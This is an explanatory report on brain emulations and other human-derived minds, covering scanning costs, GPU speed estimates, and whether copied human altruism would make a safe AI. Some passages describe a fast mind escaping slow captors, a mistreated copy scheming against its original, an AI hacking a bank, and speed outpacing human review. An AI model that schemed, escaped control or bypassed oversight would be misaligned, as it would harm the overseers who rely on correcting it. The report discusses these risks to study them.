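# Human-derived minds at machine speed: their risks, and whether human altruism is a safe basis for AI

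## What human-derived minds are and what is in dispute

Human-derived minds are software minds whose design or behaviour comes from people. The best-known kind is the emulation, often called an upload, which is a program that reproduces a particular brain's components and their interactions closely enough to behave as that person would. No one has built an emulation of a human or any other mammal. Two other kinds require no brain scan. Brain-like AI uses the brain's learning methods or drives without copying an individual. Behavioural copies, which already exist, are models that have learned from what people say and do.

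Interest in human-derived minds comes largely from AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm. People have long experience of judging and restraining one another, so a powerful program that thinks like a human may seem easier to trust than one that does not. But a human mind in a computer would no longer be in a human situation, because it could run faster than any brain, back itself up and copy itself. One question is whether such minds would keep human limitations while gaining speed, memory and the ability to multiply, and whether that combination would create dangers of its own. Another is whether human altruism is steady enough that an artificial agent built on it would be benevolent.

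### What each kind copies and leaves out

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe making an emulation by scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and using the scan to build a software model that, on suitable hardware, behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who still knows contract law, still has her preferences, and has to decide whether to let someone else pay for a second copy of her.

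An emulation copies the brain's neurons, their connections, and the update rules that determine how the brain's state changes from one moment to the next, including the slower changes in neurons and synapses on which learning and memory depend. The emulation leaves out most of the body and any detail finer than the level its builders choose. Omissions can matter a good deal. Hanson expected that a model that wasn't quite good enough, for example because it got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, would probably go mad. A partial emulation deliberately leaves out more, reproducing some of the brain's working parts or methods but not a whole person.

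Brain-like AI copies the way the brain works without copying any particular person. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised 2026), Steve Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, divides the brain into two parts. He puts more than 90% of its volume, including the cortex, in a "learning subsystem" that starts out knowing nothing. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a "steering subsystem" that sends the learning subsystem its rewards. These include the social drives, inborn rewards that make people care about others' feelings and opinions. Byrnes imagines an AI with a human-style learning subsystem and a single invented drive, to increase a company's bank balance. It might serve its owners well until it became competent enough to hack the bank. He expects developers to leave out the social drives by default, because nobody yet knows how the brain implements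 them and because intelligence does not seem to require them, since high-functioning sociopaths can plan and do science perfectly well.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a real example of behavioural copying. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the current version of the study, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 was then given one person's interview and survey answers and told to imitate that person on questions whose answers it had not seen. On a standard social survey, it picked the person's own answer 72.8% of the time. When the participants were asked again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Always guessing the most popular answer scores 59.3%, so most of the model's raw score requires no knowledge of the individual.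 The interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency.

The participants also played five economic games with real stakes, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Here the interviews added little. A model that knew only a player's demographic details predicted these choices about as well as one that had the whole interview, with average errors of 0.27 and 0.29, compared with 0.21 when the players' own repeat choices were the prediction. The simulated players also made choices too close to those that would earn them the most. These games are the part of the study nearest to altruism, so the results are discouraging for anyone hoping to copy a person's generosity from a transcript.

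### Reproducing behaviour and reproducing its cause

A program can reproduce a person's behaviour without reproducing the process that causes it. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore distinguish simulation from emulation, and define the difference mathematically. The brain's state at time t is x(t). Inputs I change the state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a second rule g determines the behaviour the state produces, so that the output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A program with its own state X and rules F and G simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

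The definition is too demanding if taken strictly. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny errors grow until the copy behaves differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard that requires only that the model's errors stay below the noise a working brain already tolerates. The copy then does something the original might have done, though not necessarily what the original would have done.

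*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model that has learned from someone's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Max Schons, who led the project, told the Allen Institute for an article published in May 2026 that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, which replicate some human behaviour on a different architecture.

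A simulated population can match real people's answers question by question and still contain few individuals who resemble them. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) had six language models fill in surveys of 100 questions as people of a given sex, age and so on. They then measured how far real respondents were from the nearest simulated one. A score of 1 means as close as a second sample of real people would come, and higher scores mean a worse match. On one large survey of values, the models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A simple generator that drew each answer independently from the human totals did better, at 1.16. The models had little more than demographic details to go on, so the result does not carry over directly to copies that draw on long interviews.

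This matters for safety because the original person never experienced the conditions that cause concern, great speed and great power over others. A record of the person's past behaviour is therefore a weak guide to how a copy would act in those conditions. Copying the mechanism gives a better reason to expect the copy to react as the person would have, provided the copy is accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate matter of degree, so a program can qualify as an emulation even if it is a poor one. Hanson compares uploading to moving software to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the software works. The builders of an upload could therefore run a mind whose motives they had neither designed nor examined.

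### Faster, better, more numerous

The speedup factor, k, is the number of subjective hours, meaning hours as the mind experiences them, that pass in one hour of clock time. Hanson assumed very advanced hardware and pictured an upload about seven millimetres tall that ran roughly 260 times faster than a person. At k = 260, an eight-hour day holds 2,080 subjective hours, which is a year of forty-hour weeks. If a colleague at ordinary speed takes one minute to answer a question, the upload waits four hours and twenty minutes in subjective time.

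Running a mind faster doesn't make it think better. The uploaded lawyer at k = 260 gets through a year's reading by evening, but with the same judgement, the same blind spots and the same capacity to hold an argument in her head. Thinking better would take a change to the mind itself. No increase in speed would let her solve a problem that she couldn't solve in a lifetime of trying. From outside, though, it can be hard to tell faster thinking from better thinking, because many problems can be solved by spending enough time on them.

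Copying a mind has different effects from speeding it up. One lawyer running at k = 100 for a day does a hundred days of work, and so do a hundred copies of her running at ordinary speed for the same day. The fast lawyer can follow one line of thought for more than three months, but she also ages by that much, and her outlook may change. The copies age only a day, but they have to divide the work and agree with one another. They begin identical and, as Hanson notes, diverge as their experiences differ. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, similarly separates these advantages, arguing that emulations might outdo humans through speed and copying and still be less intelligent than other forms of AI.

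### Altruism, and why human desires are not enough

The word altruism has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In psychology it means acting for another's good for its own sake. In biology it means behaviour that lowers the actor's reproductive success and raises another's, whatever the motive. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic in the biological sense, though it presumably has no thought of anyone's welfare. A retired woman who sends money anonymously to a stranger may be altruistic in the psychological sense without reducing her reproductive success. People who would trust an upload are counting on psychological altruism, but much of the theory about where altruism comes from concerns the biological kind, and it takes a further argument to draw conclusions about one from the other.

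"Aligned" here means reliably acting for the good of the people affected. Having human desires does not ensure this. Two brothers who each want the whole of an inheritance have human desires, but neither is acting for the other's good. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, favour the brain as a model for safe AI, but they concede that humans wage war, prefer their own family and political side, and often fail to cooperate across social boundaries. A complete copy of the brain would reproduce these traits too. They don't think copying an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, would solve the problem, because the copy might get physical details wrong or have different experiences, and even identical twins can lead very different lives. They propose working out which features of the brain support cooperation and reproducing only those.

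### From Hanson's essay to the 2025 report

Robin Hanson, then an AI researcher and later an economist, published *If Uploads Come First* in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994. He supposed that designing intelligence from scratch would be harder than scanning a brain, so uploads would arrive while human labour was still worth paying for. Most of the essay works through the economic consequences. An upload would agree to be copied if it expected the copy's life to be worth living, and copies of a few such uploads could fill a whole profession, driving wages down to the lowest that any of them would accept. The uploads who multiplied would be capable people who value life even when it is hard, so selection would soon begin to change human values. Hanson thought uploads were unlikely to seize power as long as they lived and traded among ordinary people, since revolts come more often from groups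 that a society has set apart, and he advised against treating uploads as property.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before, turned Hanson's premise into an engineering problem with three parts: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the resulting model. The workshop deliberately avoided ethics, identity and the effects on society. *State of Brain Emulation* used the same definitions in 2025 and reported large advances since the roadmap, mostly in worms, flies and young zebrafish, but it also left out the ethical and social questions. As a result, the engineering is covered in long technical reports with many expert contributors, while the argument over whether an upload would be safe has gone on largely in essays and forum posts. The Allen Institute's article puts a human emulation a few decades away. AI that doesn't copy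 anyone's brain has advanced much further, whereas Hanson supposed that emulations would come first.

### The positions

Some hold that a copied person is the safest powerful mind available. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a forum post, argues that scanning someone and running the copy faster would produce a more powerful agent whose aims match the original's almost perfectly, which it calls an existence proof. The post admits that a mistreated copy might scheme against its original. It also treats greater speed as greater intelligence, and the copy's aims match only one person's, so it is no better aligned with everyone else than the original was. The choice of whom to copy therefore matters. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Eth's suggestion that emulation is probably the best path to safe AI, especially if the people emulated are particularly moral, but answers that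 a copy may be less moral than its original because its surroundings and abilities will differ. *A world of competing human emulations* proposes emulating more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that less depends on any one person.

Others see the same upload as a person with unchecked power. Humans can be selfish and cruel, as 80,000 Hours puts it, and digital people would not age or die, so their values might stay in force for a very long time, in the worst case as a permanent tyranny. Even a kind person who acts for subjective centuries, with nobody quick enough to object, would have many chances to make a serious mistake.

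A third group doubts that any of this will matter. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on whether emulation is worth funding as a safety measure, concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. It finds that most of the value of early investment comes from one narrow scenario, in which a worldwide halt to AI gives emulation time to mature. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* adds that the research would produce partial emulations first, and that these would give AI developers dangerous capabilities.

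Some of these views are compatible. For example, someone can believe that a faithful copy of a decent person would be safe and also that nobody will have one in time. The direct conflict is between people who would trust the copy and people who fear its power. They disagree about how much a decent person's conduct depends on ordinary circumstances, such as having equals and needing other people.

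No human emulation exists to observe, so all the evidence on that point is indirect. Engineering estimates can bound when a copy might be possible, how fast it would run and what it would cost, but not what it would want. Theories of altruism identify the conditions that keep people cooperative, so researchers can ask which of those conditions a fast copy would lose. Experiments on people can isolate a cause, but they usually involve small sums and short periods, and they are always at k = 1. Records of rulers and of people in long isolation involve higher stakes than a laboratory can, but those who gain power are rarely a random sample, so the effects of character and circumstance are hard to separate. Experiments on AI systems that have learned from human behaviour are the only ones on agents that already run in software and can be copied at will. However, these systems learned the behaviour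 without having the brain that produced it, so when one acts selfishly, the fault may lie in the imitation rather than in the people it imitates.

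## Engineering evidence on whether a brain could be copied and how fast the copy would run

Emulating a brain takes five steps: preserving it, scanning it, tracing the wiring in the scan, fitting a model to the neurons, and running the model on a computer. Scanning destroys the brain, so the person copied would have to die first. No one has yet carried out all five steps well enough to emulate any animal, even a worm with 300 neurons.

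### The five steps

The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except those for the mouse model. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes that model, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

| | Worm (*C. elegans*) | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 300 | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Wiring traced | Whole brain, in about ten animals | Whole brain and nerve cord | 1 mm³ of cortex, partly checked | About 1 mm³ of cortex, mostly unchecked |
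| Neurons recorded at once | About 150 | Tens of thousands | About 1 million, at two images a second | About 100 with one probe |
| Leading model | 136 neurons, crawls in zigzags | Whole brain, feeding and grooming | Nearly 10 million neurons of cortex | 86 billion very simple neurons |

Preservation means fixing the tissue chemically before it decays. This is routine in small animals, but in a large brain the chemicals have to reach every cell through the blood vessels soon after the heart stops. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation, a charity, gave a prize to a team that had preserved a whole pig brain with its synapses still visible under an electron microscope. Researchers disagree about how much an emulation would have to capture. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving people for possible revival, describes one camp that thinks reproducing what each relevant part of the brain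 does with its inputs is enough, and another that thinks the parts must also physically interact as they do in a brain, which might require special hardware.

Researchers have two main ways to scan brain tissue in enough detail to see synapses. Electron microscopes image slices tens of nanometres thick. Expansion microscopy soaks the tissue in a gel that swells it, sixteen-fold or more in recent work, so light microscopes can pick out synapses. Expansion microscopy also lets researchers label particular proteins, which electron microscopy mostly can't do. Those proteins affect how a synapse behaves.

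The 2026 memo on whether emulation is worth funding as a safety measure gives rough costs for scanning a human brain. It starts from an estimate that 20 electron microscopes could scan a mouse brain in four years, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so scanning it would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost about $100 billion. The best expansion method is slower, at about 900,000 microscope-years. A light microscope that works 56 times as fast already exists, but its resolution is coarser. If engineers could reach that speed at the finer resolution, the scan would take 16,000 microscope-years and cost perhaps $4 billion.

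Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. The corrections took 33 person-years for the fly. In the human sample, experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron, or about 300 billion hours if scaled to a whole brain. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that checking a mouse brain by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the whole mouse map could take five years and $100 million (*Building Brains on a Computer*, Asimov Press), thanks to expansion microscopy, coloured protein labels for telling neurons apart, and better tracing software from Google. Nobody has yet shown that these work together on a whole mouse brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary from the same project, forecasts that the cost of tracing a neuron, about $16,000 for the worm in 1986, will approach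 $1 by 2030. Tracing a human brain at that price would still cost $86 billion.

Tracing a brain produces only a wiring diagram, which leaves out much of how the brain works. The worm's diagram has been available since 1986, yet no model does everything that a worm does. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated worm neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often took routes that the diagram didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. In the mouse, however, the size of a synapse is a reliable guide to its strength. If more such relationships hold, modellers could work out much of what a neuron does from its appearance. They will need to do this for brains as large as a mouse's, because no known method can record every neuron in one.

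A team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. The team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its own members, so the simulation was much more a test of the computers than of any idea about his brain. A Stanford initiative announced in November 2026 plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on five years of new data, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is useful or feasible.

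### A fly in a virtual body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company said it had uploaded a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the program. The brain is a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons wired as in a real fly. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, fires when the total passes a threshold, and resets. Every 15 milliseconds the program feeds the brain what the virtual body senses, reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and uses it to steer the body, which has 87 joints.

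After Shiu's team adjusted a single number in the brain model, the overall strength of the synapses, 91% of its 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, matched experiments on real flies. But much of the model is assumption. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, points out that only the pattern of connections and the number of contacts come from the map. Every neuron has the same threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these cell by cell.

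The walking is much weaker evidence, because the brain model doesn't produce it. Eon used separate controllers, trained to imitate the way flies walk, and the brain model only sets things like when to turn and how fast to go. A virtual fly can also walk without a model of a fly's brain. Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team attached a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained the connection between the two until the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network might do the same. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, agreed that the fly is "not a full blown copy".

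A human emulation could mislead people in the same way. If its builders attached a language model to handle speech, it might talk like the original person even if the emulated brain was working badly.

Better maps should reduce the guesswork. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system, and The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes how local circuits throughout it work together to produce behaviour. Eon could use that wiring to replace some of its hand-made controls. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company plans to emulate a mouse within two years and a human later. That looks very optimistic, because the largest piece of mouse brain traced so far is about 0.2% of the whole.

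### Why the update rules are the hardest part

Eon's fly has almost no capacity to learn. The hardware estimates in the 2025 report also leave out long-term learning, as most work on emulation does. A brain model without long-term learning has fixed connections, so it might respond sensibly for seconds or minutes but could never form a lasting memory.

Neurons change at several speeds. A neuron reacts to its inputs within milliseconds, according to equations that physiologists have tested for decades. Recent activity makes a synapse stronger or weaker for up to a few seconds. Learning changes synapses over minutes and hours, and neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones over days and weeks. The slower changes involve more of the cell's chemistry, including the production of new proteins, and scientists know less about the rules they follow.

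The main obstacle is that examining a synapse in enough detail destroys it, so researchers see its state only once, but they need to know how it changes over several days. They can grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them all in the same way and examine different ones at different times, but these neurons may not behave like neurons in a brain. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but treats the number needed as unknown. The neurons also need one to three months to mature, whatever the budget. But the field might have to do most of this work only once, since people probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules by which their synapses change.

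A mistake in a slow rule could go unnoticed at first. Suppose a copied woman's synapses retain fear slightly too well. On her first day she has all her original's memories and opinions, and her friends notice no difference. But every quarrel affects her more than it would have affected the original, and a year later she is anxious and suspicious. Nobody can check whether the original would have changed in the same way, because the scan killed her. The memo's author compares the likely effect of such errors to that of long-term drug use, which leaves a person recognisable but alters their learning, emotions and personality. Larger errors might put the copy into states that no living brain can enter.

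The evidence for this comparison is that small chemical changes alter people. Some antidepressants affect how people process emotion. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form memories, and so does lack of sleep. By contrast, some people who have lost a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak, which suggests that the fast rules can tolerate more error. Benzodiazepines fit this contrast less clearly than the memo implies, because they act on fast signalling by strengthening inhibition between neurons. But the drugs show that a change too slight to stop someone talking normally can still affect memory and mood.

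Current tests couldn't detect such a change. ZAPBench, one of the most advanced, scores models of a young zebrafish's brain on how well they predict the next 30 seconds of its activity, whereas a person's patience or honesty shows over years. A copy of a good person could therefore pass every test on the day it started and later develop a different character, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make a safe agent this way.

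### How fast a first emulation would run

Assuming engineers had solved all these problems, the memo calculates how fast the emulation could run on H100s, a type of GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

The first constraint is memory. The model divides each neuron into five connected compartments and stores a few numbers for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so the program can save a great deal of arithmetic by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it, but it must still keep the state of every synapse in memory. By storing many of the numbers less precisely and discarding the weakest synapses, the author reduces the total to about two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate one to three petabytes, though without long-term learning. An H100 GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so the author settles on roughly 20,000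 of them.

The second constraint is time. The program has to update the neurons every 100 microseconds of brain time. The computer therefore has 100 microseconds to compute each step at human speed, and only 100/k microseconds at a speedup factor of k.

The arithmetic for one step goes as follows:

- Dividing 86 billion neurons among 20,000 GPUs gives each GPU 4.3 million neurons.
- Each neuron needs about 345 operations per step, so each GPU has to do about 1.5 billion.
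- An H100 can do about 130 trillion operations of this kind per second, so the step takes it about 11 microseconds.

Updating the neurons takes 11 microseconds per step. At k = 5 the computer has 20 microseconds per step, which leaves about 9 for updating synapses and passing signals between GPUs. At k = 10 it has 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neurons alone. Even if everything else took no time, k could not reach 9.

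Renting 20,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour. That pays for one hour of the emulated person's time at human speed, or five hours at $8,000 each if the emulation runs five times as fast (k = 5). The author puts the cost of a senior professional at $200 an hour, so an emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the person it was copied from. The same GPUs could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

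These figures are rough. The AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices that contain the calculations, and no one has run anything like this emulation. The Fudan simulation used a similar number of GPUs and much simpler neurons, but ran at least 65 times slower than a brain. Discarding weak synapses is also untested and might change the person. Keeping them raises the estimate to 40,000 GPUs and $80,000 an hour.

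### Why other writers expect much higher speeds

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a typical emulation that runs about 1,000 times faster than a human. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) uses speeds of 10,000 and a million times human speed to illustrate what a fast mind could do. Both writers have in mind how much faster electronics are than brains. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. Signals travel at up to about 120 metres per second in neurons and at a large fraction of the speed of light between chips.

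The memo's limit of about five is based on the chips and prices of the mid-2020s. The memo also predicts that emulations will arrive only after AI has matched human abilities, when H100s may no longer be in use. The estimate is therefore a better guide to what today's hardware could do than to how fast the first emulation will run.

Spending more would close some of the gap. With 200,000 GPUs, each would have a tenth as many neurons to update, and the arithmetic would allow a k of almost 90, for $400,000 an hour. Communication then becomes the obstacle. At k = 100 a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. The author treats this as a firm barrier, but it may be avoidable. A signal takes about a millisecond to pass from one real neuron to the next, so the GPUs might need to exchange signals only every ten steps or so. The network would then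 become the limit nearer k = 1,000.

Chips with more memory would make an emulation cheaper without making it faster. Some newer GPUs hold 288 gigabytes, so about 7,000 of them could store the same brain. But each would have to update 12 million neurons, and if it did arithmetic no faster than an H100, the limit on k would fall to about 3.

The amount of detail needed in each neuron matters more than any of this. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that an emulation would need between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second, depending on how much of the biology it has to include. The simplest neuron models in common use need at least 80 times less arithmetic than the memo's five-compartment neuron. If they were good enough, updating the neurons would no longer limit the speed. If each neuron needed 500 compartments instead of five, the same 20,000 GPUs would run the person at less than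 a tenth of human speed. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and reproducing someone's speech may require a different level of detail than reproducing her temperament.

Special chips can already run artificial neurons much faster than real ones. BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg University, uses electronic circuits whose voltages change continuously, following the same kind of equations as a neuron's. The second version runs about 1,000 times faster than biology, which shows that Hanson's typical speed is physically possible for small networks. Each chip has only 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses, so it would take about 170 million chips to match a human brain's neurons and 1.3 billion to match its synapses. Intel's digital Hala Point system has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and Intel says it can run them all at 20 times the speed of a brain. Matching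 one person's synapses would take more than 1,300 of these systems. Both machines also use simple neurons, so they will be most useful if simple neurons are enough to copy a brain.

The last possibility is distillation, training a smaller network to do what the full emulation does. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10^15 operations per second would probably be enough to match what the brain does. That is hundreds of times less than the memo's emulation needs, and a handful of GPUs could supply it, so a distilled mind might run very fast. But the memo expresses doubt that distillation would preserve how a person's beliefs and memories develop over months or years, because the full emulation might have to live through those years to produce the training data. A distilled network would also be closer to a behavioural copy than to an emulation, and so a weaker guide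 to what the person would do in new circumstances.

### What neuroscientists expect

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, some of whom specialised in memory. While 70.5% agreed that the brain holds long-term memories mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, the respondents did not agree on which physical details matter. Their median estimate was about 40% for the chance that any long-term memories could be recovered from a static picture of a brain's structure, and also about 40% for the chance that a preserved brain could in theory provide enough information for a successful emulation. The median predicted dates for emulation were around 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human.

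The two 40% answers suggest real uncertainty among people who know the subject. Recovering "any" memories is also a low bar, since a copy could keep a few memories and still have the wrong character. Kendziorra, who co-wrote the survey, works for a foundation that promotes preserving people after death, but a median of 2125 is very unlikely to be the result he wanted. The dates are less informative, because few neuroscientists have experience forecasting large engineering projects.

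People who work on emulation are more hopeful. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, could arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so a large investment could change this timeline considerably.

Advanced AI could change them too. By the memo's estimate, it would make tracing almost free and greatly improve the design of experiments, but a human emulation would still take at least six months, and more realistically over a year, after AI reached that level. Preparing the tissue takes weeks and growing neurons takes months. The team would also want to see the whole process work on a mouse first, because a person could be scanned only once.

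## What a single human mind would gain and keep at higher speed

A person who woke up in a faithful emulation would have almost the same mind as before the scan. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) surveys the ways software minds could outdo people. He concludes that nearly all of these advantages, apart from faster hardware and copying, depend on how easily someone can modify the mind. A single unmodified copy would therefore gain speed and backups but keep most human weaknesses.

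### What a copy keeps and what it loses

A faithful copy would still have a small working memory. On The Jim Rutt Show podcast, Rutt tells Hanson that people can hold about seven words or numbers in mind at once, but only three or four images. Rutt thinks a mind with room for a hundred items would understand what it read in a way no human can. Hanson answers that people already extend their memories with records and recordings. Notes would help a fast copy store a long argument, but she could still consider only a few pieces of it at a time.

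She would keep her biases too. Sotala gives the example of someone estimating a company's growth over the next five years who instead answers an easier question, how fast it has grown so far. Speed would give her time to notice the mistake, because she could recheck her reasoning and still meet the deadline. But Sotala also describes a theory that people often reason to justify a first emotional reaction. If that is right, she could end up using the extra hours to build a more persuasive case for the wrong answer.

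Sleep, boredom and slow learning would also remain, because the emulation reproduces the processes that cause them. At k = 1,000, eight hours' sleep takes 29 seconds of clock time. A skill that takes 2,000 hours of practice still takes her 2,000 subjective hours, or two hours by the clock. If she has to practise with a human partner, her speed saves almost no clock time.

In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson says that emulations would have mostly the same desires as humans, including those that no longer serve a purpose. A copy might still get hungry without a body to feed, or want to beat her rivals when she has no need to compete. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought the wish to win was a reason for caution. He argued that humans evolved to see competition as deadly, and that a mind designed from scratch might be more benign.

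Other limitations would disappear at once. An emulation has no ageing body, and if a fire destroys the computer, someone can restart her from a backup, but she depends on whoever controls the computer and the backups. Resets could also remove fatigue. Sotala describes a scheme, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, of saving an upload while she is rested and motivated, deleting the running version when it tires, and starting again from the saved one. But the reset also erases everything she has learned since the save. That hardly matters for a one-day task such as checking a contract, but a scientist needs to remember yesterday's results. An emulation doing long work would have to keep her memories, and would probably keep any boredom that had built up too.

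Removing the remaining weaknesses would mean editing the brain model. Sotala suggests that an upload could imitate the effects of drugs or neurosurgery, and might be able to remove a bias or the neural effects of boredom. Editing a brain model would probably be harder than improving a designed AI, since uploading might become possible before anyone fully understands the brain. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, compares the brain to spaghetti code, software so tangled that a change in one place can have effects anywhere. She warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. Some edits might also be hard to reverse. Sotala imagines an upload who can't bear the thought of her friends dying, gives herself the delusion that they will always be alive, and then may not want to correct it.

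### Whether a mind without an ageing body grows old

On the podcast, Hanson says that an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, which he considers typical, would have to retire after roughly a subjective century because its mind would have become too fragile to compete with younger ones. At that speed, a subjective century takes about five weeks of calendar time.

Hanson blames accumulated learning for this, so on his account removing the ageing body would not help. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he proposes that any system that adapts to its circumstances tends to become more fragile and harder to adapt to new ones, a pattern he has seen in software, product design, species and brains. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected that some of the most successful software is old and heavily modified, such as Linux, which began as a tool for one type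 of personal computer and now runs much of the internet. In reply, Hanson distinguished a system's architecture from its content, which people can change without disturbing the rest. He argued that Linux could grow because its architecture suited a stable problem, but that people usually have to start again when a new problem needs a different architecture.

If this applies to minds, an old emulation could go on learning facts in her field but would struggle if the field's basic assumptions changed. Stanford Center on Longevity's *Longevity Literacy* reports that mental speed and abstract thinking peak at around 20, while knowledge and vocabulary increase until about 65 and moral reasoning improves throughout adulthood. These findings neither confirm nor refute the idea, because living people's tissue ages as they gain experience, and it is hard to tell which makes them less flexible. An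 emulation without cell ageing would separate the two. Until one exists, the limit of a subjective century is a guess by analogy, and the true limit could be much shorter or longer.

### How long a year would feel

The table shows what three speeds would mean for a mind that ran without a break. A k of 5 is close to the limit that the hardware estimates gave for 20,000 mid-2020s GPUs, 1,000 is Hanson's typical speed, and 10,000 is one of Bostrom's illustrations.

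| Speedup factor (k) | Subjective time in a clock year | Apparent wait for a one-second human reply | Subjective time while a supervisor sleeps for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 years | 5 seconds | 40 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | about 17 minutes | about 11 months |
| 10,000 | 10,000 years | about 2.8 hours | about 9 years |

In a passage of *Superintelligence* quoted by the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup in front of someone whose mind runs at 10,000 times human speed, and says the cup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet. That is somewhat too long, since a cup falls a metre in 0.45 seconds, which would feel like an hour and a quarter. Even so, a mind that fast could not hold a conversation with someone thinking at normal speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, suggests that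 a fast mind might cope by having a tiny body or living in a virtual world. Its surroundings would then keep pace with it, but its human colleagues would still take just as long to answer.

### Why speed could be dangerous

A supervisor could manage an emulation at k = 5 much as managers already supervise staff. Each morning she would find a working week's output, and she could read the important parts. At k = 1,000, a week passes for the emulation during a ten-minute coffee break. If it misreads a result at five o'clock on Friday and nobody looks until nine on Monday, it will have had more than seven years to design other work around the false result, teach it to colleagues and forget that it was ever in doubt.

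Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within a few years, as the prisoner experiences time. Five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the captors, who would hardly have time to discuss what the prisoner was doing. But the example assumes that thinking is enough to find a way out. If the prisoner has to talk a guard into opening the door, each second of the guard's speech would last more than eleven days for the prisoner.

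A faster mind can therefore defeat some safeguards much more easily than others. A human who watches for trouble and presses a stop button has to react in time. A bank transfer that needs a human signature doesn't depend on anyone's reaction time, because nothing happens until the person signs. But if a reviewer takes an hour over each request, an emulation at k = 1,000 waits six subjective weeks for an answer. Its owners would be under pressure to drop the reviews, especially if a competitor had already done so.

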